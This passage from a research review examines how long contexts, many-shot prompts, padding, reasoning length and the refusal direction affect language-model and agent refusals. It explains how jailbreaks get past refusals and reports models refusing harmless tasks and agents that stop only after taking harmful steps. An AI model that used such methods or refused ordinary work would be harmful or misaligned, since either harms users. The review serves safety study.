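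An answer counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the maximum score for fulfilling the harmful request. Partial help and confused answers therefore counted as safe, so these figures are not refusal rates. Some of the high safety scores for explicit requests may also come from models that overlooked the request. In a check with harmless requests, GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, handled 95% of explicit requests without filler but only 75% at 64,000 tokens.

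The same check shows that the low scores for inferred aims are not due to difficulty in combining the pieces. When the pieces implied a harmless aim, GPT-oss-20b worked it out in 95% to 100% of cases at every length. At 64,000 tokens, with four pieces, it worked out every harmless aim but responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap.

The comparison between explicit and inferred requests has another weakness. A model answering an explicit request must supply the harmful information itself, but the scattered pieces of an inferred request could already contain technical details. A model that answered an inferred request may therefore have been partly summarizing the prompt. It still failed to recognize a harmful aim, but it may have given the user less new information than the scores suggest.

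GPT-oss-120b was about equally safe wherever the pieces appeared in the context, though the question always came last. The distance between the pieces had more effect on this model. Across contexts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, 86% of its answers were safe when the pieces were side by side and 68% when they were spread out. For GPT-oss-20b, the difference was less than two percentage points.

### More reasoning before the answer

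The researchers also varied how much GPT-oss-120b reasoned before it answered. Without filler, 72% of its answers to inferred requests were safe at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. At 64,000 tokens, the figures were 12%, 40% and 63%. More reasoning therefore helped most in long contexts, but more than a third of the answers at 64,000 tokens were still unsafe at high effort. The low-effort figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper also reports a low-effort average of 27% across context lengths, which is slightly too low to be consistent with them.

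GPT-oss-20b's reasoning shows that, at 16,000 tokens, the model combined the pieces without recognizing the harm in 73% of cases at low effort and 13% at high effort. Cases where it gave a warning but complied anyway fell from 20% to 10%. The researchers suggest that working out the request's aim and judging it compete for the same limited reasoning. Their evidence doesn't prove this, but it fits the finding by Zaremba and colleagues that more reasoning makes models more resistant to other attacks.

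GPT-oss-20b's reasoning averaged about 300 characters at low effort and about 3,900 at high effort, and longer reasoning takes more time and computing power. If other models behave similarly, a company that reduces reasoning to save money will weaken safety most on the longest documents.

### Whether longer contexts are less safe

Benchmarks disagree on whether longer contexts make models less safe. Huang and colleagues first placed irrelevant text before the questions of a short multiple-choice safety test and found that Llama 2 7B's scores fell significantly as the text got longer. However, they had extended the model's context window to 16,000 tokens, about four times its original limit, so the lower scores may reflect a general loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

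Their later results on six newer small models show no general decline. When they raised the context limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of safe responses rose from 43% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 49% to 44% for Llama 3.2 3B. The other four models changed by less than two points. Raising the limit affects only documents longer than 32,000 tokens, so the overall shares would understate any effect. In *When Refusals Fail*, some agents refused significantly more often with added padding, though the researchers doubt that safety training caused these refusals.

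The studies may disagree partly because they compared different lengths. The GPT-4o models became less safe within the first 500 words, and most of the drop in the average for inferred aims came within the first 16,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues' comparison starts at 32,000 tokens, by which point much of the decline may already have happened.

This doesn't explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which became steadily less safe with length in *LongSafety* and slightly safer in *LongSafetyBench*. The model had to write an answer in *LongSafety* but only choose one in *LongSafetyBench*, so length may weaken a model's refusals more than its ability to recognize a safe response. No one has tested this by giving the same model both kinds of task on the same documents.

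## The case that models lose ability, not only safety, in long contexts

The third explanation for weakened refusals is that a long context makes a model worse at everything, including refusing. To decline a harmful request, a model has to find the request, understand it and respond as post-training taught it to. A model that does any of these badly may comply because it missed the harm, or may refuse a harmless task because it misread it. A change in the refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that safety training has become stronger or weaker. If this explanation is right, scores on harmless tasks should fall at about the same context lengths where refusals change.

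### The decline on harmless tasks

Scores on harmless tasks also fall in long contexts, though unevenly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on eight abilities, mostly at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Each model received one overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. The million-token score was 24.3% lower on average, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 with reasoning turned off. When a text was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut out its middle, so missing text may account for part of the decline.

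Some abilities declined much more than others. GPT-5.2's score for retrieval, which means finding particular items in a long text, fell from 88 to 47 out of 100, and its question-answering score fell from 75 to 31, but its score for learning from examples was still 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 98 for learning from examples, while its retrieval score fell from 85 to 50. A model that loses other abilities in long contexts may therefore still be vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits its ability to learn from examples.

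Models also get worse at declining questions that have nothing to do with safety. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. The median loss between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 points, and much of the decline came from invented answers about things the documents never mention. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of invented answers rose from 42% to 54%. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, however, Claude Haiku declined far more questions with false premises as the context grew.

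Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) attribute it to length itself in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They placed up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts of a problem and the question. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without filler. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when they hid the filler from the model but kept the distance between the facts and the question.

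Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, attributes the decline in retrieval to what the added text contains. Liu placed a made-up code number in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for it at the end. With neutral filler, such as random words or numbers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the right code at least 96% of the time. When the filler consisted of similar statements with other codes, some of them for the same item, accuracy fell to 11–21%.

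Liu also challenges the evidence from hidden filler. In the longest contexts, the model's accuracy fell by 46 points when the filler was hidden from it, but did not fall when the same filler was visible. Blank space also did harm: 4,096 tokens of it lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 59% to 36%, while ordinary neutral text lowered it by less than two points. These results come mostly from very small models, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning.

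That distinction could matter for refusals, because spotting an openly harmful request is closer to retrieval, while recognizing a concealed aim takes reasoning. This may be why long filler text weakened leading models' safety less on explicit requests than on requests whose aim they had to infer.

### AI agents with padded contexts

In *When Refusals Fail* (December 2025), Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues measured both ability and refusals in AI agents, models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a search engine. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a public benchmark with harmful and harmless versions of its tasks. Its tools are simulated, so an agent can attempt a fraud or a disinformation campaign without doing real damage.

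The researchers used 44 tasks in their easiest form, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that poor planning would not hold the agents back. Each task had a checklist that scored the agent from 0 to 1 on criteria such as whether it called the right tools in the right order. A judge model decided separately whether the agent had refused. The judge did not read the padding, so a long context could not confuse it.

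The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and came in four kinds: random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia and textbook passages on subjects related to the task, and descriptions of other tasks that the prompt told the agent to ignore. The researchers placed the padding before the task or immediately after it. The table shows the results for random padding after the task.

| Model | Context window | Score on harmless tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
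|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Fell from about 80% to 40% | Fell to about a third | Rose from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell to zero | Fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 points | Rose slightly, then returned to its starting level | Dipped, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens | Low throughout, with a slight fall | Very high throughout |

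According to the paper's abstract, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but according to the main text it halved, which would put it at about 40%. Refusals fell considerably either way, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

With 44 tasks, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The changes in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast are much larger, but the small changes in DeepSeek-V3.1 could be due to chance. The DeepSeek comparison also uses a padding length of 200,000 tokens, which is more than the context window the paper lists for the model.

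GPT-5's steady refusals are the most reassuring result, but the researchers tested it on harmless tasks only up to 10,000 tokens because its early results were stable and the runs were expensive. Its ability could have declined undetected at greater lengths.

With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less than it had with 200,000, but its scores kept falling and were similar on harmful and harmless tasks. At that length, loss of ability probably limited the harm the model could do more than refusals did.

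### What the padding contained and where it stood

GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks also depended on the kind of padding. It was highest with fiction, followed by related passages, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. The low score with task descriptions fits Liu's finding that competing material lowers performance most. But some of the descriptions were of harmful tasks, which could also have prompted refusals. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order, partly because it already refused so often.

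On both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, scores on harmful tasks fell faster when the padding came after the task. The researchers suggest that agents have trouble following instructions far back in the context. This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that a harmful request was more likely to succeed when placed before the filler than after it. But their test needed only one answer to a short request, while an AgentHarm task requires several steps in the right order. Distance from the request may therefore make a model both less likely to refuse and less able to complete a long task.

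Results also varied by type of harm. GPT-4.1-nano's scores fell more steeply on disinformation and fraud than on hate speech, and its refusals rose earlier for financial fraud and illegal activities than for other categories. The researchers conclude that performance degrades faster on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. An average over all categories would hide these differences, though each category contains only a few tasks.

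The study is also limited because it did not include any Claude models and it filled contexts with novels or random tokens, while real agents' contexts are full of code and tool output. It accessed the models through commercial services that may apply their own safety filters, so some refusals may not have come from the models.

### Comparing harmful tasks with harmless ones

A fall in completed harmful tasks can mean that a model refuses more or that it has become less capable. Comparing the same model on equally difficult harmless tasks at the same length helps to separate the two. If a model completes an attempted task equally often whether or not it is harmful, then

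harmful tasks completed = share of harmful tasks attempted × completion rate on harmless tasks

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 harmful tasks and 100 harmless ones at two context lengths, and the model never refuses a harmless task.

| | 2,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 60 | 20 |
| Harmful tasks attempted | 40 | 80 |
| Harmful tasks completed | 36 | 24 |
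| Harmless tasks completed | 90 | 30 |
| Harmful completions as a share of harmless ones | 40% | 80% |

In long contexts, the model attempts twice as many harmful tasks but fails at most of them, so it completes a third fewer than in short contexts. This makes it look safer even though it refuses less often. If a later version refused as rarely but could complete 90% of the tasks it attempted at 200,000 tokens, it would complete 72 of the harmful tasks, three times as many as the current version does at that length.

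GPT-4.1-nano's results roughly fit the formula. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, which multiplies the expected harmful score by 0.63. Its harmless score halved. Together, these changes should multiply the harmful score by about 0.32, which matches the reported threefold drop. Loss of ability therefore explains slightly more of the drop than refusals do. The calculation is approximate because AgentHarm gives an agent partial credit for steps it completes before refusing.

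Like the invented model, Grok 4 Fast refused less and also accomplished less. But its harmless score at 200,000 tokens was zero, so it cannot be used as a divisor. The fall in refusals is also ambiguous. The researchers compare the model's behavior between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens to mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same output whatever the input. A judge that checks only for refusals would not count meaningless output as a refusal.

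The comparison also fails if a model refuses harmless tasks, as Grok 4 Fast sometimes did. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which tests agents on AgentHarm, handles this by reporting refusals on harmful and harmless tasks separately. It also reports scores for only the runs where the agent did not refuse, which show how capable the agent is when it acts. However, the harmful tasks an agent agrees to do may be milder or simpler than the ones it refuses, so the two sets of runs may not be equally difficult.

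*SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use websites, shows why refusals should be counted separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer harmful tasks than the other models, partly because it refused about 58% of the directly worded ones, far more than the others did. Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. Without the refusal counts, Claude's low completion rate could have been mistaken for lower ability.

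### When harder tasks look safer

The same problem arises when tasks become harder for reasons other than length. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave eight models 375 harmful and 60 harmless tasks that required short, medium or long sequences of tool calls. Some models refused more often on the longest sequences. The researchers call this the "Complexity Paradox" and attribute it to planning failures that appear as refusals.

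To separate judgment from planning, Ma and colleagues reran the tasks and gave the agent the correct tool at each step. Qwen3-235B-Thinking then refused 70% of harmful tasks, up from 27% when it had to choose the tools itself. They conclude that planning suppresses refusals. The result supports the idea that refusing depends on the same limited capacity as the rest of the task, but doesn't prove it, because the correct tools may also have made the harmful purpose easier to see.

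Ma and colleagues did not lengthen the context, so their findings apply to long prompts only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a more demanding task could either keep a model from refusing when it otherwise would or make it refuse for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### Early and late refusals

An agent can refuse a harmful task at once, or begin it and stop partway. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the usual AgentHarm judge reads every message the agent writes and records a refusal if one occurs at any point. A run can therefore count as a refusal and still have a harm score above zero.

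*When Refusals Fail* counted refusals made before any tool call separately from those made after at least one. Only a small share came after a tool call, but that share grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The researchers find this worrying because an agent may collect someone's private data before it stops. They suggest that a long context may weaken a model's ability to recognize harm at the start.

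The number of late refusals is a poor measure of harm by itself. GPT-5 refused about 76% of Ma and colleagues' harmful tasks and Qwen3-235B-Instruct about 74%, but three-quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started work, compared with 3% of Qwen's. The researchers also calculated a harm progression score for each task:

harm progression = harmful steps carried out ÷ harmful steps in the task

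GPT-5 averaged 0.137 and Qwen 0.242, so on these tasks the model that stopped late did less harm than one that usually refused at the start or not at all. A test in long contexts should measure both when an agent refuses and how much it does before refusing. If late refusals increase and harm progression also rises, the delay is harmful, but if harm progression stays flat, the agent is probably stopping after harmless preparation.

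### Refusals and gibberish on harmless requests

Long contexts can cause models to refuse harmless requests. In *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, asked models to copy a long string of repeated words with one word changed. GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of these requests with a standard apology, typically starting at around 2,500 words. Claude Opus 4 did not attempt 2.89% of them. In one case, it cited the risk of reproducing copyrighted text, although the text was just "San Francisco" repeated.

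These refusals are rare, but they show that a model can write a safety-style refusal to a harmless request just because the request is long and strange. They support the suspicion in *When Refusals Fail* that something other than safety training caused some of the added refusals. A developer can check this by measuring refusal rates on both harmful and harmless tasks at each length. If both rates rise together, the model is probably not getting better at recognizing harm.

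Other models produced nonsense. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote only strings of dashes. Qwen3-8B did not attempt 4.21% of the tasks, and in one answer it wrote repeatedly that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Chroma left such answers out of the accuracy scores and reported how often they occurred.

Safety tests need the same separate count, because a search for refusal phrases would treat an answer about the beach as compliance. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) is a partial example. It reports refusals, a guardrail classifier's judgment of whether answers to harmful requests are safe, and the perplexity of answers to harmless requests. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so garbled writing usually scores high. But fluent nonsense can score low, as can repetitive text, which is easy to predict, so a person or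 a stronger judge would still have to read a sample.

### How accurate the harmful answers are

An answer can be fluent and on topic but still wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attack gets past its refusals. Few people can check whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers used questions with known answers and made models treat them as forbidden. They did this with a system prompt, with fine-tuning, or by rewording school mathematics problems to be about counting bombs instead of apples, for example.

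They define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the attack) ÷ normal accuracy

The accuracy after the attack covers only questions the model did not refuse, so the tax is separate from the attack's success rate. A tax of zero means the model answers as accurately as it normally does. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school mathematics problems. Under one attack, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, the tax reached 91%, leaving about 8% of the answers correct.

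The researchers found no clear relation between the tax and the success rate. Attacks that got past refusals equally often could result in very different accuracy, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of how useful the answers are.

To check that the rewording itself did not lower accuracy, they also wrote a matching version of each bomb problem about things like unicorns, and kept only the problems whose unicorn versions the model could solve. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose own safety training made it refuse most of the bomb problems, successful attacks still lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

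Many-shot jailbreaking with 50 to 200 examples succeeded less than 20% of the time on multiple-choice biosecurity questions when a system prompt told Llama 3.1 70B to refuse them. But in most of these tests, models lost little or no accuracy when the attack worked. This goes against the idea that models comply with many-shot prompts only because they are confused, since a confused model should also make more mistakes.

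However, the examples came from the forbidden topics, so they may have helped the model with the questions as well as persuading it to answer. Two hundred short examples also probably total well under 100,000 tokens, and some agents in *When Refusals Fail* had lost more than half their ability by that length. At that length, an attack could have a high success rate and a high tax, so tests would have to measure both to tell whether the answers were dangerous.

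## Does the number of examples, their strength or the number of tokens matter most?

Each harmful example added to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, so a rising attack success rate fits both the in-context learning explanation and the length explanation. Researchers can tell the two apart only by changing one property of the prompt while holding the others constant.

| Change to the prompt | In-context learning predicts | Length predicts |
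|---|---|---|
| More harmful examples, same number of tokens | More compliance, if shorter examples carry as much evidence | No change |
| More tokens of neutral filler, same harmful examples | No change | More compliance |
| Larger harmful share, same number of tokens | More compliance | No change |
| Stronger harmful examples, same number and length | More compliance | No change |

When the total length is fixed, as in the first row, researchers have to shorten the examples to fit more in, and a short example probably carries less evidence than a long one. If evidence is proportional to length, 2,048 short examples carry as much as 128 long ones, so the length and in-context learning explanations predict the same success rate. Kim and colleagues found roughly equal rates on Llama 3.1 70B when they filled the context with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. They treat this as evidence for the length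 explanation, but it fits in-context learning about as well.

### Fewer but stronger examples

On the Bayesian account, an attacker with stronger examples needs fewer of them. In the earlier case, the prior odds were one in a million, and 20 examples that each doubled the odds made them even. If each example multiplied the odds by 32, four would be enough.

In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported jailbreak success rates above 80% on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with a few well-chosen examples, although ordinary few-shot prompts almost never worked on Llama 2 7B. Stronger examples can therefore make up for having fewer of them. Because these models accept at most 8,192 tokens, the results also show that refusals can fail without a long context.

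The same approach did much worse on a newer model. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) reran it on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 harmful requests. It succeeded on 2% of them with eight examples, 58% with 64 and 60% with 128. Plain many-shot prompts with the same numbers of examples succeeded on 2%, 48% and 42%. Stronger examples still helped on this model, but only in the longer prompts.

Ma and colleagues also tested their own strengthened examples on Llama 3.1 8B, using the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. The attack succeeded on 43% of the requests with 16 strengthened examples, while it took 64 plain examples to reach 45%. In this comparison, strengthening the examples reduced the number needed for a similar success rate by about three-quarters.

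### Combining examples with a second technique

According to Anil and colleagues, adding a second jailbreak to the planted dialogues lowers the intercept of the power law, so an attacker needs a shorter prompt. In the earlier invented example, with C = 8 and α = 0.5, the attack needed 64 examples. Halving C to 4 reduces that to 16.

Lowering the intercept, log C, by one divides the number of examples an attacker needs by e^(1/α), or about 7 if α is 0.5. Anil and colleagues therefore doubt defenses that only raise the intercept. Such a defense might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining techniques.

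Kim and colleagues found that a jailbreak and harmful examples can have a large combined effect on Llama 3.1 8B. With the plain instruction, the model complied with no requests even after 512 harmful examples. The public jailbreak that forbids refusals succeeded on 28% of requests by itself, 91% with one harmful example and 93% with two. But the rate fell to 44% with eight examples and zero with 16, as the examples pushed the jailbreak further from the request. Anil and colleagues saw no such reversal with the technique that pushes the model toward an agreeable opening.

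### Different content at the same length

In Kim and colleagues' tests of Qwen 2.5 7B, prompts of equal length had different success rates depending on their content, which suggests that length isn't the main cause. The table shows the success rates with about 128,000 tokens of filler and the role-play instruction.

| Filler | Success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 87% |
| Harmless examples | 71% |
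| Essays | 68% |
| Half harmful, half harmless examples | 50% |
| Meaningless prose | 18% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 8% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 4% |

The rates range from 4% to 87% at the same length, so content mattered a lot on this model. The harmful share doesn't explain the order either, since the half-harmful mixture did worse than harmless examples alone. Redundancy could explain why one repeated harmful example was much weaker than 512 different ones. Yet on Llama 3.1 70B, repeated examples and meaningless prose were among the most effective fillers.

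Kim and colleagues base their case for length largely on the sharp rise in compliance near 128,000 tokens. Only two of the six models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, showed that rise with harmful examples of all three lengths. The researchers also extended the Qwen models' context windows with YaRN, which may have affected how those models behaved in very long prompts.

### Why the two main studies disagree

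Anil and colleagues found that attack success on Claude 2.0 rose steadily with the number of examples, while Kim and colleagues found long ranges where adding examples had no effect or even reduced success. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

One difference is that the power law describes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer, while Kim and colleagues counted harmful answers. They also used greedy decoding, which can hide a large rise in the probability of a harmful answer. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B's NLL fell while the attack success rate stayed near zero.

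Kim and colleagues object that the NLL of a compliant response falls in any long context. Researchers could check this by measuring the NLL of a refusal in the same prompts. If both fall equally, the odds between complying and refusing haven't changed. The choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because Anil and colleagues also found that success rates rose on Claude 2.0.

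The added instructions probably matter more, since compliance rose and fell most clearly when the instruction was adversarial. With the plain instruction and harmful examples, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 2% of requests at 128 examples, 10% at 256 and 92% at 512. Each added example multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.013 between 128 and 256 examples, and by about 1.018 between 256 and 512. The simplest Bayesian account predicts a roughly constant factor like this. The estimate is rough, since 2% of 50 requests is a single request. Llama 3.1 70B fits this pattern less well, with compliance of 6%, 4% and 78% at the same three points.

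Without the adversarial instruction, these two models behaved somewhat like Claude 2.0 but needed many more examples. Claude 2.0 already complied with 29% to 65% of malicious requests at 128 examples. We would expect newer models to need more examples if developers had trained them against the attack, as Meta reported doing for Llama 3.1.

Training against long-context attacks can't be the only reason models differ, however. In Ma and colleagues' tests with 32 plain examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 32% of AdvBench requests, compared with 9% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3% for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Yet Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the three that Ma and colleagues described as having had such training.

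The source of the examples is another possible reason. On Llama 3.1 8B, Ma and colleagues' plain many-shot prompts succeeded on 45% of AdvBench requests with 64 examples, while Kim and colleagues' prompts succeeded on none, with either the plain or the role-play instruction. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because Ma and colleagues tried each request three times and counted a success if any attempt worked. Even so, their single attempts must have succeeded at least 15% of the time on average to reach 45% over three attempts.

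Ma and colleagues had uncensored models write their examples, as Anil and colleagues did, whereas Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets. To explain why varied topics helped in the 2024 experiments but not in theirs, Kim and colleagues suggest that the attack may depend on showing a model harmful patterns it hasn't seen before. If developers used the same public datasets in safety training, examples from them might even prompt a refusal.

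Some of Kim and colleagues' results count against this. An uncensored model wrote many of the answers in their single-topic sets, yet Llama 3.1 8B never complied with more than 15% of requests when its prompt contained these sets. The questions came from public datasets, though, so the sets were not entirely new material.

### More examples do not always help

Ma and colleagues report that attack success did not always rise with the number of examples. The table gives the plain attack's success rate on AdvBench, as judged by the guardrail classifier Llama Guard 3.

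| Model | 8 examples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 16% | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| GLM-4 9B | 34% | 34% | 32% | 36% | 33% |
| OpenChat 3.6 8B | 44% | 45% | 48% | 51% | not tested |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 2% | 3% | not tested | not tested |

GLM-4 9B reached its full success rate with eight examples, and 120 more made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 64 examples. Its fall from 45% to 42% could be chance, since the margin of error with 520 requests is about four points. But with the strengthened examples, the success rate fell from 74% to 58% between 64 and 128 examples, which is too large a drop to be chance.

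Ma and colleagues offer two possible reasons, but they didn't test either. Small models may retain information from long contexts less well than large ones, so later examples add little. Developers may also have trained newer models on many-shot prompts with a particular number of examples, which would protect the models better at that number than at others. The first reason is more plausible for models with small context windows, because OpenChat began to write gibberish beyond 64 examples and OLMo 2 beyond 32.

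The results also varied with the set of requests. On Qwen 2.5 7B, plain many-shot prompts reached a success rate of 51% on HarmBench but only 11% on AdvBench. Ma and colleagues attribute such gaps to HarmBench's copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set and are fulfilled by most models anyway. That explains only part of the difference, because if Qwen fulfilled every copyright request and 11% of the rest, its rate would be about 33%.

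The results also depended on the judge. With 32 examples, 46% of Qwen's answers to AdvBench requests contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard 3 rated only 9% as harmful. When Ma and colleagues read the answers, they found that many were harmless text loosely related to the request. This casts some doubt on the 92% that Kim and colleagues measured on the same model, since their judge mainly checked for acceptance.

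### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could separate the effects of the number of harmful examples, the context length and the surrounding content. It might use 0, 8, 32 and 128 harmful examples of about 250 tokens each, in contexts of 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens. The rest of each context would be unrelated prose, prose on the same subject as the request, or harmless questions and answers. All 36 combinations would fit in the million-token windows of current models. Every prompt would include the same plain instruction, with any harmful examples directly before the request.

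Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

- If in-context learning is the main cause, compliance should rise with the number of harmful examples at every length, and unrelated prose should make little difference.
- If length weakens refusals by itself, compliance should rise with the number of tokens even with no harmful examples.
- If dilution protects the model, eight examples should have less effect in 800,000 tokens than in 50,000.
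- If the model is losing ability, it should also do worse on equally difficult harmless requests at the same lengths.

The researchers would need to record the NLL of both a harmful answer and a refusal, sample several answers to each request, and have a judge score whether those answers were harmful. They should also keep the results for individual requests as well as the averages.

With 400 requests in each combination, the margin of error would be about five points for rates near 50%. At one answer per request, each model would have to process about 5 billion input tokens and give 14,400 answers. Testing the extreme combinations first could reduce these totals.

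Two smaller additions would address the disagreement between the 2024 and 2025 studies. One is to run some combinations with both newly written examples and examples from public datasets, to test whether novelty matters. The other is to repeat some combinations with an adversarial instruction, either at the start or next to the request, to show whether length weakens refusals or only changes how well the instruction works.

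## What changes inside the model as the context grows

The experiments so far changed the prompt and scored the answers, and many of their results fit more than one explanation. If interpretability researchers can look inside the model and see what weakens a refusal as the context grows, they may be able to tell whether the examples in the prompt, its length or a general loss of ability is responsible.

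### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Such a list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and some directions in this space correspond to particular concepts or behaviors.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction for refusal in chat models by subtracting one average from another:

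r = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

Chat models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in the test. Removing this direction from the activations at every layer and token largely eliminated the models' ability to refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

To track the refusal signal in a growing context, a researcher measures how far the activations at one token, usually the last one in the prompt, extend along this direction:

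R = h · r̂

Here h is the list of activations and r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. Suppose a toy model has only two activations, which average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r̂ is (1, 0) and R is the first activation. If a harmful request gives (2.8, 1) on its own and (1.3, 1) after 50,000 tokens of other text, R falls from 2.8 to 1.3, close to the harmless average of 1.

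If R and refusals fall together, that is only a correlation. To test for causation, researchers edit the activations directly, a method called steering, and check whether the model's behavior changes.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarizes two 2025 corrections to earlier work. Many related directions can each control refusal, and models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including those for safety and those for lack of ability, and found that their directions differed. Measuring R along one direction can therefore miss part of what changes.

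### The refusal signal in longer contexts

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct measurement of how a model's internals change with context length. They studied models that reason at length before they answer. These models read their own reasoning as they continue, so the reasoning lengthens the context even when the prompt is short.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. Removing the refusal direction raised the attack success rate from 11% to 91%, so the direction controls refusals in this model. They then put the same puzzle before every request and cut off the model's reasoning about it at six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. The refusal signal for harmful requests weakened as the context contained more reasoning, especially in the late layers. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

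The refusal signal for harmless requests barely changed, which the researchers take as confirmation that it is specific to safety. But this signal was probably weak to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

Because the researchers set the lengths, this is good evidence that the added reasoning weakened the signal. The evidence that the weaker signal led to compliance is correlational and partly comes from another model. In a pilot test, s1-32B complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to almost nothing, 51% with its normal reasoning and 80% when the prompt encouraged more. The added text was always about a puzzle, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of length from that of a competing task.

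These results seem to conflict with Zaremba and colleagues' finding that more reasoning makes models more resistant to attacks. The difference may depend on what the model reasons about, since reasoning about a request can reveal its purpose, while reasoning about a puzzle mostly adds unrelated text.

Other measurements come from conversations, which are much shorter. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) measured R in Llama 3 8B at 2.35 for a direct harmful request, and at 0.13, 0.08 and about −0.01 after the first, second and third turns of an adversarial conversation. The paper attributes the decline to the model's accumulating compliant answers. However, about 94% of the drop came in the first turn, and an opening message that looks harmless would have a low R anyway.

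*ALTSTEER* (2026) provides a better control because it kept the harmful requests the same. A detector based on the refusal signal flagged 93.0% of them when they were sent alone and 89.5% when they followed one harmless exchange on a related subject, so a single exchange had little effect on the detector.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) studied conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that, in that study, Llama 3 8B's activations on its final answer moved toward those typical of harmless exchanges as turns accumulated. Compressing the conversation into a single message produced similar activations, so the content seems to matter more than the number of turns.

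No one seems to have published a measurement of the refusal direction in a prompt with hundreds of harmful examples, or in any context longer than 47,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues saw compliance rebound near 128,000 tokens, well beyond that range.

### Attention to the harmful words

One possible reason that harmless text weakens the signal is dilution. An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the earlier tokens. A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up 5% of a 1,000-token context but only about 0.1% of a 47,000-token context.

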